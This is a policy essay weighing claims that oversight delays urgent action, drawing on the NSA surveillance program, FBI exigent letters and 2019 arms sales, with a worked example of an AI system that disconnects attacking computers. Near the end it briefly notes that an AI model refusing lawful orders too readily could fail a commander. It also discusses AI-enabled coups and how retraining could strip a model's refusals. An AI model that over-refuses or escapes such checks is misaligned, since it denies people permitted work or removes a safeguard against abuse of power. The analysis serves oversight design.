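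*Did they seek a faster lawful process, or refuse one when someone offered it?* A person whose only complaint is delay should welcome a quicker check. But a refusal is useful evidence only if the offer would have fixed the delay. Senator DeWine's 2002 bill would have lowered the standard of proof but left every form and signature in place, so the Bush administration's refusal to support it is little evidence of whether delay was the real complaint.

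*Does the exemption cover only urgent actions?* If officials want the exemption because they need speed, they should be willing to limit it to urgent actions. A broad request may still be honest if nobody can sort the urgent actions from the rest in time, or if a lawyer drafted it badly.

*Does it end when the urgency ends?* Early in the surveillance program, staff assumed that it would stop soon. Managers began designing lasting procedures once it was evident that the President would keep renewing it, according to the NSA Office of the Inspector General. This wasn't sinister, but it shows how a temporary measure can become permanent without much of a decision. An expiry date doesn't settle the question, because officials can renew the measure out of habit, and some dangers do last for years.

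*Do they accept later review?* This may be the most useful question, because reviewing a decision afterward does not delay it. The NSA's own inspector general did not get access to the program until August 2002, ten months after it began. The agency's general counsel said the President would not allow it sooner. Hayden thought bringing in the inspector general was not appropriate while operations were still settling down. Officials can have decent reasons for resisting review, such as fear of leaks. Review also takes work, and the NSA complained that answering the court's and the Justice Department's growing demands for information kept analysts from their targets.

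*Could they have foreseen the urgency, or did they create it?* The public version of the report on the 2019 arms sales hid some of the relevant dates, but Engel (2020) sent the full text to members of the House Foreign Affairs Committee. Pompeo had asked for ways to proceed with sales that Congress was holding up, and his staff proposed using the emergency powers on April 3. On May 4 he asked them to finish the certification by May 24. If the department had formally notified Congress on April 3, the 30-day wait would have ended on May 3. Scheduling an emergency certification three weeks ahead is grounds for suspicion, but prudent officials also prepare for dangers they expect to get worse.

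One test is whether officials who claimed urgency then acted as if time were short. After Bush signed the first surveillance authorization on a Thursday, the NSA acted as people expecting another attack would. It called staff at home that weekend and had a watch center running around the clock by Sunday. A vendor diverted fifty servers meant for other customers, and they arrived under police escort. But when inspectors reviewed the 2019 arms sales at the end of that year, buyers had accepted and funded only $20 million of the $3.9 billion in government-run sales. The test has limits. Others can cause slow follow-up, as the buyers partly did here, and a fast start in 2001 doesn't show that the surveillance program was still urgent in 2005.

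### A thousand actions a year

Suppose an agency uses an AI system to disconnect computers that seem to be attacking government networks. A mistake could cut off a hospital, so an outside office must approve each disconnection. The agency says this is too slow and wants the system to act without any approval. It expects 1,000 disconnections a year.

| Time left to act | Actions a year | Can waiting lose the chance? |
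|---|---|---|
| Under 5 minutes | 20 | Yes |
| 5 to 60 minutes | 80 | Yes, if the answer comes late |
| Over a day | 900 | No |

The office answers half of all requests in under five minutes and the rest within an hour, so at most 100 actions can fail because of the wait. The true number is probably lower. If urgent requests get quick answers as often as others do, half of the 80 are answered in time, which leaves at most about 60 losses a year. The exemption would still cover all 1,000 actions, including 900 for which the agency has no argument about time.

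It could ask for something narrower. When the system has less than an hour, it could act at once and notify the office at the same time. The office could then review the case the next day and restore the connection.

The system has to decide which cases are urgent and will sometimes be wrong, as the agency might point out, but the arrangement can work despite a fair number of mistakes. If the system wrongly labels one in twenty of the 900 slow cases as urgent, it will act first in 45 cases where it should have waited. The office will still approve the other 855 in advance and see the 45 the next day.

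The number of reviews is a better objection. An AI system may find a hundred times as many suspicious computers as human staff did. At ten minutes each, 1,000 reviews a year take about 170 hours, which one person can do part-time. A hundred thousand take nearly 17,000 hours, or more than eight people working full-time. If the office doesn't hire them, the queue will grow and the old approval times will no longer apply. The agency could then fairly complain that there are too few reviewers. The office could hire more people or approve rules for routine disconnections, and both sides would need to measure the wait again.

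### Is the check worth the delay?

Counting lost actions doesn't show how much they matter, so it helps to compare the harm a check prevents with the value lost by waiting. The check is worth keeping when *qH* is greater than *pV*, where *q* is the chance that the check stops a wrongful action, *H* is the harm this avoids, *p* is the chance that waiting loses the opportunity, and *V* is the value of that opportunity.

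Suppose cutting off a hospital does 1,000 units of harm and stopping an attack prevents 100. If *q* is 1 percent and *p* is 2 percent, the check saves an average of 10 units per action and loses 2. Other values can reverse the result.

| Values | Check saves | Check costs | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| *q* = 1%, *H* = 1,000, *p* = 2%, *V* = 100 | 10 | 2 | Keep the check |
| Same, but *p* = 20% | 10 | 20 | Act first |
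| Same, but *V* = 1,000 | 10 | 20 | Act first |
| Same, but *q* = 0.1% | 1 | 2 | Act first |

The last row describes a reviewer who only skims the file. A review that catches almost nothing may not be worth even a short delay, but it could be better to have someone read the file properly than to drop the review.

With the agency's 1,000 disconnections, *q* at 1 percent and about 60 lost opportunities, checking every action saves 10,000 units and loses 6,000, for a net gain of 4,000 over having no check. Checking only the 900 slow actions saves 9,000 and loses nothing. So even someone who prefers full oversight to none should prefer to sort the actions first. Haste probably causes more mistakes, but even if *q* were 2 percent for the urgent hundred, checking them would save only 20 units per action and lose 60.

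People can get the answer they want by choosing *V* or *H* to suit it. The Pentagon can base *V* on a missile heading for a city, and its critics can base *H* on a military coup. This matters less than it seems for actions that can wait a day, because *p* is close to zero and multiplying it by a huge number may still give very little. It matters a great deal for actions that must be taken quickly, and there the two sides may disagree.

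The comparison also leaves out reviewers' pay, and *q* does not count the bad proposals that officials never submit because they would have to explain them. Skipping outside review may mean that nobody looks at the harm closely. For example, the State Department did not fully assess the risk to civilians from the guided bombs covered by its 2019 emergency certification, according to the inspector general's report that Engel circulated. The department disagreed that it had to.

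### How much should one refusal count?

Suppose 200 officials claim urgency, 100 of them genuinely and 100 as a pretext. Someone offers them all a faster lawful route. If 10 of the genuine claimants refuse it, perhaps because they fear leaks, and 50 of the others refuse it, only 10 of the 60 refusals come from genuine claimants. A refusal should therefore lower an observer's estimate that a claim is genuine from 50 percent to about 17 percent.

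Acceptance counts for less. Ninety genuine claimants and 50 of the others accept, so the estimate rises only to 64 percent.

These inputs are assumptions, and the answer depends heavily on them. If 30 percent of honest officials would refuse, as might happen in very secret work, a refusal lowers the estimate to about 38 percent. With the original rates, an observer who was 90 percent confident at the start would still be 64 percent confident after a refusal.

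Multiplying the signs together overstates the evidence when they share a cause. If the same officials refuse later review, and the rates are again 10 and 50 percent, multiplying lowers the estimate from 17 to about 4 percent. That result assumes the two refusals are independent, but a president who believes the Constitution lets him ignore the court will refuse both offers for that one reason, so the second refusal adds hardly anything. Likewise, a claim that fails six of the eight questions isn't necessarily twice as suspicious as one that fails three.

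### The questions applied to earlier cases

| Question | Surveillance program | FBI exigent letters | 2019 arms sales | Pentagon's "all lawful uses" demand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval slower than window? | For some leads | In some cases | Doubtful: planning took longer than the wait | Only if officers had to call Anthropic mid-attack |
| Emergency route tried? | Elsewhere; judged too slow here | Available, but not the basis for the letters | Yes, the waiver was that route | Anthropic agreed to a missile exception |
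| Faster process sought? | Early effort dropped, reason unknown | Law eased in March 2006, letters continued | No early formal notice | Pentagon rejected exceptions as a method |
| Only urgent actions? | No | No | No | No |
| Ended with the urgency? | No | No | Some services run to 2025 | Not tied to an emergency |
| Later review accepted? | Slowly | Paperwork often months late | Pompeo answered only in writing | Only within government |
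| Foreseeable or self-made? | Not at first, later yes | Unclear, no reasons on file | Partly | Largely foreseeable |
| Acted fast? | Yes, at the start | Got records fast, paperwork slowly | Mixed | Months of talks |

The surveillance program does much better on these questions in October 2001 than in 2005, so a single grade for the whole period would be misleading. The exigent letters do badly partly because staff didn't write down why they needed the records, which could reflect carelessness as much as bad faith. The last column also calls for caution, because objecting to a supplier's veto is different from objecting to a court's.

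### Losing the people who can object

Investigators could answer many of these questions because people inside the government had objected, kept notes or later talked. In March 2004, when Deputy Attorney General Comey would not certify the surveillance program, Cheney warned him that "thousands" of lives were at risk. Gonzales and the White House chief of staff then took the renewal to Attorney General Ashcroft's hospital bed. According to Comey's testimony, Ashcroft told them he was not the Attorney General at that moment and pointed to Comey.

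Bush renewed the program anyway. Comey drafted a resignation letter, and at about 1:30 a.m. on March 12 FBI Director Mueller wrote by hand that he was forced to withdraw the FBI from the program. Five days later Bush decided to stop the activities that the Justice Department considered legally unsupported, according to the Inspectors General of the DoJ, DoD, CIA, NSA and ODNI.

The program also depended on people outside the government. One company's general counsel decided against helping the NSA, and another company declined to take part because it feared lawsuits. After the New York Times story in December 2005, a company that had been handing over telephone records said it would prefer a court order. The NSA's general counsel told the agency's Office of the Inspector General that this preference drove the move to the court. In all, the NSA cleared just over 3,000 people to know about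 the program.

An AI system could collect, sort and analyze messages with far fewer people. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025) describes two ways in which police and soldiers restrain a government. They can refuse orders, and leaders cannot antagonize them too much or badly harm the communities they come from. Automation weakens both restraints. Forethought's *Policy ideas to ensure responsible government deployment of AI* gives the example of South Korea in 2024, when several military commanders refused orders during a constitutional crisis.

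*AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) extends the argument to the extreme case of a coup, which traditionally needs many conspirators but which a small group with very advanced AI might carry out alone. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) describes a related danger in ordinary law enforcement, where AI agents that enforce rules could give unprecedented legal power to whoever controls them. Both papers describe what could happen, and they assume systems more capable and more widely deployed than most governments have now. They still matter to the comparison, because if nobody inside can refuse, the outside check may be the only thing left that can stop a wrongful action, which raises *q*.

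People do not reliably object either. Fine found that for three and a half years FBI officials failed to object even to exigent letters with inaccurate statements on their face. Some NSA staff unknowingly violated the surveillance authorization because Cheney's lawyer would not let them see its terms.

Developers could try to build AI systems that object to illegal orders. *Relational Norms for Human-AI Cooperation* (2025) points out that armies expect soldiers to question such orders, and that designers can make an AI system refuse some commands too, although people disagree about which ones. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* recommends putting rules against helping with coups into the documents that describe a model's intended behavior and into the terms of government contracts. This would help, but copies of one model will probably all make the same decision, whereas soldiers decide individually.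 If the user's own chain of command can retrain the model, it can remove all the objections at once and leave the AI unchecked.

AI makes later review easier. Forethought notes that AI systems automatically create records, which other AI systems can search for suspicious behavior to flag to a court or a congressional committee. Keeping a log adds almost no time to an action. So an agency that says it has no time for prior approval needs a second reason, such as secrecy, if it also refuses to keep a log for outsiders, and it should have to defend that reason.

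### When the check is the problem

Oversight can also do serious damage, and the surveillance program is the best evidence. The leaked draft by the NSA Office of the Inspector General shows that the agency's foreign selectors fell from 11,000 to 3,000, a drop of 73 percent, under the court's January 2007 order for foreign targets. The published reports withhold the extent of this loss in coverage. The paperwork was also too heavy for the agency to sustain.

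The order for domestic targets was slower to use than the old program, but it caused no similar loss because the NSA was covering so few domestic numbers (only one by January 2009).

AI could have the same problem, since a model that refuses too readily may fail a commander who has a lawful order and no time to argue. Forethought, which wants more constraints on government AI, accepts that some of its proposals may slow adoption, and that this is a real drawback because "protecting democracy only matters if the democracy survives foreign competition". Overseers can also use delay to obstruct. The holds on some arms sales lasted more than a year without anyone having to win a vote.

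Overseers should therefore have to produce records too, including how long they took, how many requests expired before they answered and how many of their refusals later proved right. The law could also make them bear the consequences of delay. In the example of the disconnected computers, the agency could act if the office had not answered within an hour, and then report what it did. But the agency might send its weakest requests in a batch of 500 at 4 a.m. and let the hour run out, so the office would need the power to pause the deadline in such cases.
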